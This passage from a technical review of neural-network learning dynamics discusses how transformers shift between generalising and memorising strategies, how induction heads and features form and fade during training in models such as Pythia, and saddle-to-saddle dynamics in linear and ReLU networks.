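The networks' behaviour fits four strategies, which differ in two ways. Each strategy uses either how often each state has occurred (single-state statistics) or how often one state has followed another (pair statistics). Each also either generalises, by relying only on counts, or memorises, by identifying the training chain and using its stored probabilities.

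An example with two states, A and B, shows how the strategies differ. Suppose there are two training chains. One switches state 90% of the time, and the other stays in the same state 90% of the time. After the sequence A B A B A, the strategies give these probabilities for B:

| Strategy | Calculation | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| Single-state generalising | B makes up 2 of 5 states: (2 + 1)/(5 + 2) | 0.43 |
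| Pair generalising | B followed A both times: (2 + 1)/(2 + 2) | 0.75 |
| Single-state memorising | Both chains visit A and B equally often, so each gets half the weight | 0.50 |
| Pair memorising | Four switches in a row favour the switching chain by 0.9⁴ to 0.1⁴ | 0.90 |

The generalising strategies add 1 to the count for each state, so that a state that has not yet occurred keeps some probability.

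Pair memorising is the most accurate strategy on the training chains, because recognising a chain takes less evidence than estimating its probabilities. Gibson and colleagues calculated that with 128 training chains, pair memorising comes close to its best accuracy after about 100 states. Pair generalising needs about 10,000 states to match it, far more than the 256 in each training sequence. But on a new chain that switches 70% of the time, pair generalising would approach the correct value of 0.7, while pair memorising would stay near 0.9.

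Park and colleagues drew a phase diagram showing which strategy dominated at each training step as the number of training chains, M, varied from 4 to 2,048. To test whether a network used pair statistics, they shuffled the sequences, which destroys information about pairs but leaves the single-state counts unchanged. To test for memorising, they checked whether the network's predictions on sequences from new chains were closer to the training chains than to an equally large set of random ones. At intermediate M, networks first generalised from pairs and then slowly returned to memorising. With 128 chains, error on new chains dropped sharply at about step 600 and later rose again.

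They also described each network as a weighted average of the four strategies. They chose the weights using only sequences from the training chains, yet the weights predicted how error on new chains would fall and rise. This is a harder test than fitting the training sequences, but it still covers only the networks' outputs. They could reconstruct the training chains' probabilities from MLP neurons after the network returned to memorising, but not while it was generalising from pairs. The stored knowledge therefore forms late, as we would expect on either view.

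### What the two pair circuits compute

Gibson and colleagues reproduced the phase diagram in a network with one attention head per layer and a residual stream of 64 dimensions. They then treated the network as a graph with 23 connections between components. For each connection, they replaced the vector it carried with its average over a batch of sequences and measured how much the predictions changed. Finally, they cut all the unimportant connections at once to check that the remaining circuit still worked.

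The circuit for pair generalising is an induction head, which needs the first layer to attend to the previous state. The head averages the states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state, rather than copying a single item, and the second MLP turns the resulting frequencies into a prediction.

The circuit for pair memorising encodes, pools and decodes:

1. The first layer again attends to the previous state, and the first MLP encodes each pair of neighbouring states as a vector.
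2. The second attention layer pools these vectors by averaging them over the whole sequence. The average is called a task vector, because it identifies the chain.
3. The second MLP decodes the task vector, combines it with the current state, and outputs the stored probabilities.

The encoding has to be nonlinear. If the first MLP only added a vector for the first state of a pair to a vector for the second, the pairs AB and BA would have the same average as AA and BB, so the network couldn't distinguish the switching chain from the other one. Giving each pair its own vector makes the averages differ.

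To test this interpretation, the researchers took the task vector from a sequence produced by one chain and inserted it into a sequence from another. The network then predicted the next state in the second sequence using the first chain's probabilities, so the second MLP evidently gets its information about the chain from the task vector. Linear decoders also recovered the chain's identity from this vector better than they recovered the pair frequencies, at least when M was not too large for the width of the network.

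As the first section described, the second layer stops matching when pair memorising replaces pair generalising. Gibson and colleagues also measured the effective number of positions that a head attends to, defined as e^H, where H is the entropy of its attention. This number is 256 if the head spreads attention evenly over 256 positions and 1 if it attends to a single position. In the second layer, it is low during pair generalising and high during pair memorising, as expected if the head changes from selecting positions to averaging over all of them.

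### Replacement in one network, perhaps completion in another

In the kernel models, the component that produced generalisation stayed at full strength while others grew, but in the Markov-chain networks, the second-layer head stopped doing the matching that generalisation needs. A single head can't both concentrate on matching positions and average evenly over the whole sequence, so the later strategy takes over the head that the earlier one depended on. This is strong evidence for two mechanisms, although they share the first layer's attention to the previous state, much as the two strategies in the character task share a layer.

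The tracing leaves a gap, however, because Gibson and colleagues traced pair memorising in a network trained on 32 chains and pair generalising in one trained on 1,024. The 32-chain network memorises without ever forming an induction head, so its memorising circuit had not replaced one. With 128 chains, where pair generalising does come first, the traced circuit performed poorly unless the researchers restored many more connections. Inserting task vectors still worked there, so the main features of the memorising circuit seem to be present. The extra connections remain unexplained, and some may be left over from the induction head.

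The averaging circuit can also generalise. A ten-state chain has 100 transition probabilities, and a task vector with about 100 dimensions can hold the observed frequency of every transition. The second MLP can then read the relevant frequencies from the task vector without an induction head. When the researchers forced the second layer to attend evenly to all positions, all four phases still appeared once the residual stream had about 100 dimensions. In such a network, the same circuit could generalise first and memorise later, which would be closer to completing one function than to replacing one circuit with another. The 64-dimensional network has too few dimensions for this.

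Tracing the circuits also does not establish how the two predictors are related mathematically. One could be an incomplete version of the other even if a transformer computes them with different mechanisms. Pair generalising and pair memorising are both Bayesian predictors that use pair statistics. They differ only in which chains they treat as possible, just as ridge and dMMSE differ in which tasks they treat as possible. Turnbull and Simon's cumulant experiment concerns this relation in regression.

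### Whether memorising must win in the end

The free energy formula implies that, given enough data, networks should eventually memorise for any finite M. Yet Raventós and colleagues found that networks above the task diversity threshold continue to use ridge regression.

They also compared finished networks by measuring the training loss along the straight line between their weights. There was no high-loss barrier between networks trained on many tasks and a network trained on unlimited tasks, but there were large barriers between that network and those trained on fewer than 8,192 tasks. Networks above the threshold therefore seem to have found essentially the same solution as a network that never sees a task twice. A low-loss curved path can exist even where the straight line has a barrier, so this result doesn't show that networks are unable to leave ridge.

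Carroll and colleagues consider four reasons why networks above the threshold might stay with ridge: too little capacity, too little training, a loss of plasticity, and training that does not behave like Bayesian inference.

The free energy formula is compatible with finite capacity because it compares only solutions the network can implement. Suppose that perfect memorising would lower the loss by 0.002 compared with generalising, but the network's best approximation of it adds an error of 0.003. Generalising would then have both lower loss and lower complexity, so it would have the lower free energy however much data there was.

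In Carroll and colleagues' own network, though, capacity seems unlikely to be the limit. Ridge persists once there are a few hundred tasks, and 256 tasks of eight numbers each are only 2,048 numbers, while the network has 2.65 million weights. But they don't rule capacity out, because computing with stored tasks takes more weights than storing them, and smaller networks did have slightly lower thresholds.

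The regression results of Raventós and colleagues are mixed on this point. Adding layers to their four-layer network or widening its residual stream raised the threshold, as expected if capacity were the limit, but widening the eight-layer network had no effect. They also tested whether the networks generalise because they fail to tell similar tasks apart, by comparing them with a version of dMMSE that blurs each stored task into a small cloud. The networks did better on new tasks than this version did, even with the best amount of blur, so imprecise storage of the tasks is not enough to explain why the networks generalise.

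The number of weights alone can't determine the threshold either. Judging by its dimensions, the eight-layer network has about 1.6 million weights, fewer than Carroll and colleagues' network, yet its threshold is roughly 90 times higher. The two networks also differ in depth and in the noise in their data.

A network that seems to have settled on ridge might have had too little training, and might leave ridge after more steps. But in the regression experiments of Carroll and colleagues, the turning point near the threshold comes well before the end of training. Raventós and colleagues provide stronger evidence against this explanation, because the threshold did not move when they trained four times as long. If their M^0.47 rule for the step of closest approach to ridge held above the threshold, the longer training should have revealed a turn at about 19 times as many tasks, since 4^(1/0.47)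 is about 19.

This makes it unlikely that training simply had too few steps. But the delay could grow much faster near the threshold than the rule predicts, as the superlinear formula in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* implies.

**Lost plasticity.** Late in training, the network may become unable to build a new solution. As described earlier, many weights may collapse around the time the turning point would otherwise come. A falling learning rate could have a similar effect. Raventós and colleagues lowered the learning rate throughout the second half of training and stretched this schedule for longer runs, so their longest runs don't show what would happen if the learning rate stayed high.

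Gradient descent may not follow the path of a Bayesian posterior. This would explain any departure from the free energy formula, so it adds little unless researchers can say what training does instead. The Markov-chain experiments provide that account for one of their two thresholds.

### A lower threshold set by a race

The word "threshold" can refer to either of two boundaries in the Markov-chain task. One separates networks that never generalise from pairs from those that do so for a time, and the other separates this second group from networks that do so permanently:

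| Number of chains (M) | What follows single-state generalising |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Single-state memorising, then gradually pair memorising |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Pair generalising, then slowly pair memorising |
| Above about 7,000 | Pair generalising, which remains |

The threshold of Raventós and colleagues corresponds to the upper boundary, because it concerns whether a generalising solution lasts.

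According to Gibson and colleagues, the lower boundary depends on whether the network forms an induction head or memorises the chains first. The induction head takes about the same time to form whatever the number of chains, M, but memorising slows down as M grows. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on the same 94 chains from different random starts. Some formed an induction head early, while the others had not formed one after 50,000 steps, and there were few cases in between.

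An analysis of a simplified transformer without MLPs offers an explanation for how long the induction head takes to form. Random chains have weak correlations that push both halves of the induction head in the right direction. For example, the next state matches the one before the current state slightly more often than chance, which pushes the first layer to attend to the previous state. Both halves grow slowly until their combined effect becomes strong, and then the loss drops abruptly.

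For sequences of fixed length N, the analysis predicts a formation time proportional to N/log N, so formation should take about 3.2 times as long with 1,024 states as with 256. The rule also held in a less simplified transformer trained with ordinary gradient descent. It failed with rotary position encoding, which the main network uses, so it doesn't fully explain the timing in that network.

Two experiments tested the race directly. In the first, the researchers reduced the gradient through the first layer's previous-state attention to a tenth of its normal size without changing the network's outputs, and the lower threshold roughly doubled. In the second, they sped up memorising by giving the second MLP the true identity of the chain, and the threshold rose about tenfold.

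The gradient experiment is the more informative of the two. It left every solution with the same loss and the same local learning coefficient, so a Bayesian posterior over the weights would not change, but the outcome of training did. This is direct evidence that training was not Bayesian in Carroll and colleagues' sense, at least near the lower threshold. Supplying the chain's identity also makes memorising simpler, so the tradeoff and rational accounts could explain the result of that experiment too.

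### An upper threshold and the time it takes to reach memorising

To locate the upper boundary, Gibson and colleagues used the lifetime of pair generalising, which, as the section on the rational account mentioned, grew roughly as

lifetime ∝ (7,000 − M)^(−2).

Suppose the lifetime is 100,000 steps at M = 1,000. This starting value is invented, but the formula then fixes the others:

| Chains (M) | 7,000 − M | Lifetime in steps |
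|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6,000 | 100,000 |
| 4,000 | 3,000 | 400,000 |
| 5,500 | 1,500 | 1.6 million |
| 6,400 | 600 | 10 million |
| 6,940 | 60 | 1 billion |

The lifetime rises slowly at first and then extremely fast. Close to the limit, generalisation would look permanent even in a very long run, so it would be hard to tell whether the network had too little training or too little capacity. The growth also depends on exactly where the limit is. If it were 5,000, going from 1,000 to 4,000 chains would multiply the lifetime by 16 instead of 4. The fitted curve also includes an offset, so the ratios in the table apply only to the part of the lifetime that diverges.

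A separate measurement gave a similar limit, although both limits are extrapolations. The researchers counted a chain as memorised if the network's loss on it was at least 0.001 below that of the pair-generalising predictor. Beyond about 256 chains, networks memorised only some of them, and the fraction fell steadily as M grew. Extending this trend suggests that networks would memorise none of the chains at about 5,000.

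The researchers attribute the upper limit mainly to the capacity of the second MLP. In their reduced network, which has only the averaging circuit, the limit also rose steeply with the size of the task vector, but adding a layer to the first MLP made almost no difference.

Capacity is a more plausible limit here than in the regression network. A ten-state chain has 90 free probabilities, so 1,000 chains have 90,000, about as many as the network has weights, and 7,000 chains have 630,000. The network can't store all 630,000 accurately, and its approximation of pair memorising probably gets worse as the number of chains, M, grows, until it no longer beats pair generalising.

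In that case, the tradeoff account could also produce a diverging lifetime. If the achievable loss advantage of memorising shrinks in proportion to 7,000 − M, the free energy formula gives a crossover that grows roughly as (7,000 − M)^(−1), apart from a logarithm. Under the same assumption, the rational formula gives an exponent of −2 if α is 0.5. The observed exponent would favour the rational formula only if the advantage does shrink this way, which researchers would first have to measure.

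### Experiments that could separate the explanations

An obvious test is to change a network's capacity while keeping M fixed. Park and colleagues made their network four times as wide and found that pair generalising appeared only with 1,024 chains, instead of 64. With 256 chains, the narrow network generalised from pairs and the wide one did not. Since the wider network should also be able to build an induction head, they concluded that it memorises faster. But width increases both capacity and the speed of memorising, and may also reduce the penalty on complexity, so this experiment can't distinguish between the accounts.

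Reducing how much the network must store for each chain has a similar effect. With two states per chain instead of ten, pair generalising almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains. Each two-state chain has only two free probabilities, so the network has to store 4,096 numbers in total, fewer than the 5,760 for 64 ten-state chains. This suggests that the total amount to store matters more than the number of chains, but again it doesn't show whether a smaller amount helps because it is quicker to learn or because it fits more easily.

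Adding a hidden layer to the second MLP of the full transformer would be a narrower and more useful change. Researchers could train the original and deeper versions on 8,000 chains. If capacity sets the upper threshold, the deeper version should eventually memorise and the original should not. Adding the layer to the first MLP instead should make little difference. Researchers could also slow the induction head again by reducing its gradient, which should move the lower threshold but not the upper one.

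The best test for regression would be to train a network to imitate dMMSE, the memorising solution, for 512 tasks, which is above Carroll and colleagues' threshold, and then continue with ordinary training. If the network can't reach a lower training loss than ridge, capacity is the limit. If it can, and it keeps the memorising solution, that solution is available but ordinary training doesn't reach it. To test for lost plasticity, researchers could restore the collapsed weights of a network that has settled on ridge and raise its learning rate. If it then moved to dMMSE sooner than an untreated network trained for the same number of extra steps, lost plasticity would be a better explanation than too little training.

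Testing whether there are two circuits requires a network that makes the switch. Researchers could trace the circuits at many checkpoints of a single run with several hundred chains, and at each checkpoint test the network with its second layer forced to match and then with it forced to average. If both versions worked well during the switch, the network would contain two usable mechanisms at once. If neither did, the old circuit would have changed into the new one through intermediate forms distinct from both.

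## Whether language models lose structures too

The evidence for dissolving circuits comes from small networks trained on artificial tasks. In 2023, Singh and colleagues lacked the computing resources to test a large language model. The closest they came was the experiment with LLaMA token vectors, which used labelled sequences instead of running text.

Singh and colleagues suggested why nobody had yet reported a loss of in-context learning (ICL) in language models. In the character task, having more classes delayed the decline, and so did a moderate skew in their frequency. Text similarly contains many different words, most of them rare. Weight decay may delay the decline further. They cited an earlier finding that optimisers with weight decay give better language models, but only late in training, which is perhaps when ICL would otherwise fade. They worried most about small models that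 developers overtrain, using far more text than is optimal for the compute budget, to get a model that needs less compute to run. ICL could fade in such a model while the training loss kept falling, and the developers might not notice.

Training on text should also protect ICL better than the character task does. In the character task, a model can answer every training query from stored labels, but a surname in a new novel or a variable name in a program may be predictable only from earlier in the same document. A language model that stopped using context altogether would therefore have a higher training loss. But a model could still come to rely less on context for words it knows well.

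### Early word statistics

Hoogland and colleagues trained a language model with about 3 million parameters, two attention layers and no MLPs on part of the Pile, a large collection of text. They divided the run into stages at the points where the estimated local learning coefficient levelled off:

| Steps | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Predicts from bigram statistics, which record how often one token follows another |
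| 900 to 6,500 | Learns common sequences of three and four tokens, and starts to use token positions |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Forms previous-token heads |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Forms induction heads and begins to learn in context |

The model's predictions were closest to the bigram statistics at about step 900 and then moved away from them. This behaviour was transient, but the model may have kept its knowledge of bigrams. Suppose that "United" is followed by "States" 60% of the time and by "Kingdom" 40% of the time. A network that always predicts these frequencies has a cross-entropy of 0.67 with them, the lowest possible value. In an article about London, a better network might give "Kingdom" a probability of 0.95, which raises the cross-entropy to 1.82. The match gets worse because the network has learned to use more of the context, which it could do without losing the bigram frequencies.

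After the bigram stage, the model learned a larger set of common phrases and developed in-context learning, so the order was roughly the reverse of that in the character task. The two kinds of learning also overlapped. During the second stage, the heads that would later form the induction circuit were already starting to read from and write to the same part of the residual stream, before their attention patterns or the model's outputs showed any sign of it.

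Belrose and colleagues looked for the same effect in Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They generated artificial text that matched the Pile only in how often each token occurs, or only in its bigram statistics, and measured the loss on this text at each checkpoint. The loss was lowest between steps 64 and 256, then rose until about step 1,000, probably because the models' predictions had begun to depend on longer patterns, which the artificial text doesn't contain.

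Then the loss fell again, unlike in the image classifiers described earlier. After about step 8,000, the largest model's loss on bigram text declined over the course of a sequence, so the model was apparently using the context to identify the kind of text. The ability had returned, but probably through a different mechanism, so a recovery in a model's outputs is not evidence that the original structure survived.

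In the smaller models, the loss rose again late in training. Belrose and colleagues speculate that more sophisticated features eventually displace the early statistics, and that larger models have enough capacity to keep both. They measured only outputs, so they can't tell whether a mechanism dissolved or other mechanisms outweighed it. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence from 2025 that language models form a bigram subnetwork early in training. Following that subnetwork through later checkpoints would test more directly whether it dissolves.

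### Unfamiliar tokens

The closest parallel to the character task comes from *Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024). A reader of "the gluck is wug" can tell that "gluck" is a noun and "wug" an adjective, although both words are invented. To test whether language models can do this, the researchers replaced the noun and adjective in simple sentences of this form with random vectors. A random vector carries no stored information, so a model can infer its part of speech only from context.

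The researchers used the MultiBERTs, a set of models trained to fill in missing words. At each checkpoint, they trained a probe on real nouns and adjectives. The probe is a simple classifier that predicts a word's part of speech from the model's internal vectors. They then applied it to the random tokens. At the seventh layer, the probe's accuracy on these tokens rose sharply early in training but had fallen to chance by the end.

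The researchers also swapped real words, as in "The happy is dog", so that a word's usual part of speech conflicted with its position. This resembles the flipped-label test. As training continued, the probe's answers depended more on the word and less on its position. The seventh layer's advantage over the embedding layer, which has no access to context, also became negligible, shrinking faster for common words than for rare ones. In-weights learning (IWL) replaced the earlier reliance on context, with the part of speech stored in each word's own vector.

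However, the probe is trained only on real words. Once a real word's vector encodes its part of speech, the probe may rely on that stored information and make no use of a contextual signal that is still there. The drop to chance could then mean that IWL outweighs the contextual mechanism, at least in what the probe reads.

Anand and colleagues also found the effect without a probe, in Pythia-1.4B. They gave the model a syllogism: "all X are Y, all Y are Z, therefore all X are …" They counted the model as correct if it rated Z more likely than Y. When X, Y and Z were ordinary letters, accuracy rose to nearly 100%. When X was a random vector, accuracy rose early in training and then fell below the 50% expected from guessing.

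A score below chance means that the model preferred Y. An induction head would also give Y, because Y followed "X are" earlier in the prompt. The result shows that the model lost an ability with unfamiliar tokens, but it may still be copying from the context, using a simpler rule than the syllogism requires.

### Why unfamiliar tokens may fail, and a remedy

In a small model trained on an artificial part-of-speech task, Anand and colleagues found that the vectors of nouns and adjectives gradually formed separate clusters, far from the random vectors that all tokens start with. The model lost its ability to handle random tokens just as a classifier could first tell the two clusters apart. With most training distributions, the model continued to use the context for some known words even after its accuracy on random tokens had dropped to zero. This suggests that the ability disappeared because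 the mechanism for using context, though still present, no longer worked on vectors unlike those it was trained on.

Their experiment with GPT-2 large supports this reading. They trained the finished model for 2,000 more steps on Wikipedia text, replacing about a tenth of the tokens with random vectors at each step and restoring the original embeddings afterwards. Accuracy on syllogisms with an unfamiliar token rose from 2% to 93%, while accuracy with ordinary letters hardly changed. The same amount of ordinary training left accuracy on unfamiliar tokens well below chance. The model could already solve the syllogism with familiar letters, so it probably only had to learn to accept unfamiliar vectors, which is easier than rebuilding the whole mechanism.

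Resetting the embeddings during training also prevented the loss in the artificial task. The researchers compared three procedures on data where a few words were very common and most were rare:

| Embeddings | Unfamiliar tokens at the end | Common words at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Never reset | Fails | Uses stored information |
| Reset every 1,000 steps throughout | Nearly perfect | Uses the context |
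| Reset regularly at first, then left alone | Nearly perfect | Uses stored information |

Constant resets make stored word information useless, so the model has to rely on context. Stopping the resets once the model has learned to use context lets it add in-weights learning (IWL) without losing in-context learning (ICL). Increasing weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1 made little or no difference, so weight decay may not protect ICL for unfamiliar tokens, although it preserved ICL in the character task. Anand and colleagues leave the use of resets in large-scale training to future work.

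### Induction heads that change their function

The best evidence that a language model reuses a structure comes from *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025). The paper compares induction heads with function vector heads, whose output represents the task that a prompt demonstrates.

1. Record the head's average output on prompts with ten correct examples of a task, such as giving the opposite of a word.
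2. Shuffle the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Put the recorded average in place of the head's output, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.

In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads at about step 16,000. Many heads that ended up as strong function vector heads had earlier been as good at induction as the dedicated induction heads, but their induction scores declined as their function vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed from a function vector head to an induction head.

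They consider two interpretations. Induction may be an early stage that some heads abandon once the function vector mechanism works better. Or a head may do both jobs at the end, with a lower induction score because its attention is divided. The first doesn't explain why some function vector heads never had high induction scores. The second fits poorly with an ablation result in which removing function vector heads that had little induction ability still greatly reduced accuracy on tasks demonstrated in the prompt. Either way, the head survives and gains a new function, while other induction heads remain.

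The remaining induction heads still matter for some purposes. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but spared the strongest function vector heads, models with more than a billion parameters did about as well on the demonstrated tasks as when random heads were removed. But removing induction heads reduced how much a model's predictions improved between the 50th and the 500th token of ordinary text, which is how Olsson and colleagues had measured ICL.

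Whether the successor memorises is less clear. A function vector head still takes its information from the examples, so the change is not a switch from in-context learning (ICL) to in-weights learning (IWL). But the head resembles the memorising circuit in the Markov-chain networks, which also replaced matching with a vector that identified the task. If a function vector only selects among tasks the model learned in training, a model that relies on it could become worse at entirely new ones. Accuracy on ordinary language tasks can't show whether this happens, because the training text may contain many similar tasks.

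### Features that appear and disappear

Heads are large units, and a head may persist while the information it carries changes. Researchers can follow smaller units with a crosscoder, a network that describes the internal activity of several checkpoints using one shared list of features. Each feature corresponds to some pattern in the text and has a direction in the activity, given by a separate vector for each checkpoint. A vector of nearly zero length means the feature is absent at that checkpoint.

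*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) applied crosscoders to 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Some features were present in the random starting weights and gradually decayed. These were never learned, so they don't count as structures that form and then dissolve. Most learned features began to form at about step 1,000, and most lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints.

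That figure indicates more persistence than it seems to, because only 21 of the 32 checkpoints come from step 1,000 or later. A feature that forms at step 1,000 and lasts to the end is therefore present in just 66% of them. A short lifetime also doesn't prove that a feature disappeared, since it may have formed late.

*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026), which covers Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, puts more emphasis on turnover. Features emerged, died and reorganised about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. If both rates are averages per step, about 29% of these changes happened in that first 1%, so most still happened later. A group of about 50 features was largely fixed by the end of the early period, and removing them together did far more damage than removing the same number of other features.

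Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, measured which features affect a particular ability. In Pythia-1B, they estimated how much each feature helped the model choose a verb that agrees with its subject. They then divided each feature's effect among three checkpoints, which they label by the amount of text seen so far:

| Feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
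|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Compound nouns, especially in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| The word piece "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The compound-noun feature is the clearest transient case, because almost all its effect falls at the middle checkpoint. The feature for "man" lost nearly all its effect and later regained it. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common either pattern is. The shares also measure a feature's effect on only one task, so a feature that stops affecting verb agreement may still exist and serve another purpose. Bayazit and colleagues find a general shift from features for specific tokens towards more abstract ones, so the later features here seem to generalise more than the ones they replace.

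Features can also appear to vanish because they change direction, and a search along one fixed direction could miss a feature that is still there. Ge and colleagues found that most features turned so sharply at about step 1,000 that their directions before and after were nearly unrelated. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) reports that directions keep drifting after features have acquired their meaning and settle only late in training.

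### What remains untested at scale

In every Pythia model that Yin and Steinhardt followed, accuracy on tasks demonstrated in the prompt continued to rise gradually until the end of training. The models were trained on about 286 billion tokens, which is roughly 41 per parameter for the 6.9-billion-parameter model and 4,000 per parameter for the 70-million-parameter one. The continued rise is some evidence against a general loss of in-context learning from overtraining, at least within runs of this length.

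It doesn't rule out a shift from in-context learning to in-weights learning on familiar material. Many of the tasks use both the examples in the prompt and knowledge stored in the weights. In a task about opposites, for instance, the examples show the model that it should give opposites, but the opposite of "hot" is stored in the weights. Accuracy could rise because the model stores more word pairs, even if it uses the examples less. Researchers could separate the two kinds of learning by using tasks with new or flipped labels, if they tested the model at many checkpoints and trained it well past the usual stopping point.

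None of these studies shows a text-trained model losing the ability to learn from examples made of familiar words. None traces a working ICL circuit in such a model until it dissolves and a memorising circuit replaces it. The largest model studied has 12 billion parameters, so the results don't establish what happens in much larger models. Changing only the training data would give the strongest evidence about the cause, but as Barez and colleagues note, researchers rarely do this at realistic scale because it is expensive.

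## What transience does to the claim that simple structure comes first

The simple-before-complex claim combines three claims:

- Ordering: simpler structures form before more complex ones.
- Accumulation: early structures remain, and later ones add to them.
- Rising complexity: the complexity of the whole network never falls during training.

A network can satisfy one claim without the others. For example, one that learns a simple rule, discards it and then learns a complicated one satisfies the ordering claim but not the accumulation claim. Only a structure that dissolves counts against the accumulation claim. A transient behaviour is not enough, because outputs can also change when a network adds a component and loses nothing, as in the earlier example with a fast and a slow component.

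### A network that only accumulates

All three claims hold in a deep linear network under the right conditions. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the training equations for a network with one hidden layer. As in the salmon example, they split the correlations in the data into modes, each with a strength s, its singular value. The network's version of a mode is a product u = ab, where a is the weight from the input pattern into the hidden layer and b is the weight from there to the output pattern. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the other:

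τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab),

where τ sets the unit of time. If a and b start equal, the product obeys

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u).

Growth is slow while u is small, then fast, then slow again as u approaches s. Starting from u₀, the mode reaches half its final strength at

t = (τ/2s) log(s/u₀ − 1).

Suppose the data have two modes, with strengths 3 and 1, and the network's learned strength for each starts at 0.001. The network has half learned the strong mode by 1.3τ and the weak one by 3.5τ.

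| Time (in units of τ) | Strong mode | Weak mode | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.007 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 2.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.96 | 0.002 |

Smaller initial weights separate the two steps further. If both modes start at 0.000001, the half-times are 2.5τ and 6.9τ, and the error stays close to 1 for much of the time between them. On this plateau the network is near a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but some direction still leads downhill. The strong mode is complete there, and the weak mode is so small that it hardly grows. Training passes from the saddle where both modes are zero to the one where only the strong mode is present, and then to the full solution, a pattern called saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

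The network never unlearns the strong mode. The growth rate 2u(s − u) is positive whenever u lies between 0 and s, so u can only rise towards s. The equation for each mode also does not involve the other, so the weak mode does not affect the strong one when it forms. This independence requires uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, and modes that start in separate directions of the hidden layer. When training starts from ordinary small random weights, the modes compete at first, which delays learning, but the formula was still a good approximation in simulations.

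Saddle-to-saddle dynamics of this kind therefore supports accumulation, and for the same reason it can't produce a structure that dissolves.

### The same pattern in other architectures

Zhang and colleagues extended the theory to fully connected, convolutional and attention layers using two general facts. First, a wide network can compute the same function as a narrow one, for example when two units have the same weights or one unit is set to zero, and some of the narrow network's resting points then become resting points of the wide network, usually saddles. Second, units with equal weights receive equal gradients, so their weights stay equal and the wide network continues to act like a narrow one. Training can therefore leave a saddle where the network acts as if it had one unit, follow a path on which it acts as if it had two, and approach the next saddle.

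The network follows such a path only if some part of it grows much faster than the rest. This difference in growth comes from the strengths of the modes in the data in linear networks, and from the initial sizes of the heads in linear attention, which omits the softmax. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the second case with the equation dv/dt = v². If one unit starts at 0.0010 and another at 0.0009, the larger reaches 1 at time 999, when the smaller has reached only about 0.009.

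These two sources lead to different predictions, and simulations confirmed them. Making all the modes equally strong removed the plateaus between them in a linear network but only shortened those in linear attention. Adding heads shortened the plateaus in linear attention, but adding hidden units to the linear network made little difference.

The general theory gives the number of working units at each saddle, but it does not require old units to keep their functions when a new one joins, so it does not imply that learned structure accumulates. For example, a ReLU network, whose output is made of straight pieces, could move an existing kink when it gains another. Zhang and colleagues analysed the dynamics only in two-layer networks and relied partly on heuristic arguments. Large random initial weights also generally prevent the stages from appearing.

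Results for deeper networks mostly concern a single escape from a saddle. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) studies how gradient descent leaves the saddle at zero. Along the best escape direction, the largest singular value in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as large as any other, a factor of 2 in layer 16. Deeper layers therefore begin this escape close to rank one.

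In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari trained a small transformer to predict line breaks in text of fixed width. The model formed a one-dimensional internal representation of the character count just as its predictions became accurate. During this change, the attention weights received low-rank updates and the loss briefly curved downwards in one direction, as expected near a saddle. Smaller initial weights delayed the change. Ablating the representation had no effect early in training but did increasing damage later. These results are evidence that the structure formed at a saddle, but they show no sign that it replaced another.

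### What makes a learned component disappear

A component can disappear only if its training depends on the other components, and correlated inputs are enough to create that dependence. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, Pesme and Flammarion (2023) studied regression in which every coefficient is a product of two weights. They proved that, as the initial weights shrink to zero, training jumps between saddles, each of which fits the data as well as possible using only some of the coefficients.

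When the input features are nearly uncorrelated and the true coefficients differ enough in size, the network learns the coefficients one at a time, largest first, and loses none. Correlated features can behave differently. In one example with two features, the coefficients take these values in turn:

(0, 0) → (0.2, 0) → (0, 1.6) → (−0.2, 2).

The first coefficient starts out positive because its feature partly substitutes for the second feature. Once the second coefficient is in place, the first should be negative, so it returns to zero before changing sign. The loss falls at every jump, even though the network has discarded something it had learned. In larger problems the number of active coefficients can also fall, which contradicts the claim that complexity rises if that number is the measure of complexity.

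Limited capacity may be another connection. Saxe and colleagues show that if a linear network has fewer hidden units than the data have modes, the only stable solution uses the strongest modes. Suppose the modes again have strengths 3 and 1, but the network has only one hidden unit. The weak mode starts at 0.001, and the unit's weights along the strong mode start a million times smaller than those along the weak one.

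The weak mode then forms first and passes 0.95 at about 5τ. But throughout training, the weights along the strong mode grow relative to the others by a factor of e², or 7.4, per unit of time. They catch up at 6.9τ, and the weak mode then shrinks to zero. The squared error falls from 10 to 9 and then to 1.

Such lopsided initial weights are contrived, since the strong mode would usually form first from an ordinary random start. But the example shows that when modes compete for one unit, saddle-to-saddle dynamics can replace one solution with another. Both solutions have rank one, so the earlier one is no simpler by unit count.

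The first-layer heads in the character task resemble this single unit, although there the later strategy also reuses the second layer. A penalty on large weights is a third way a network can lose a component, as in Nguyen and Reddy's model.
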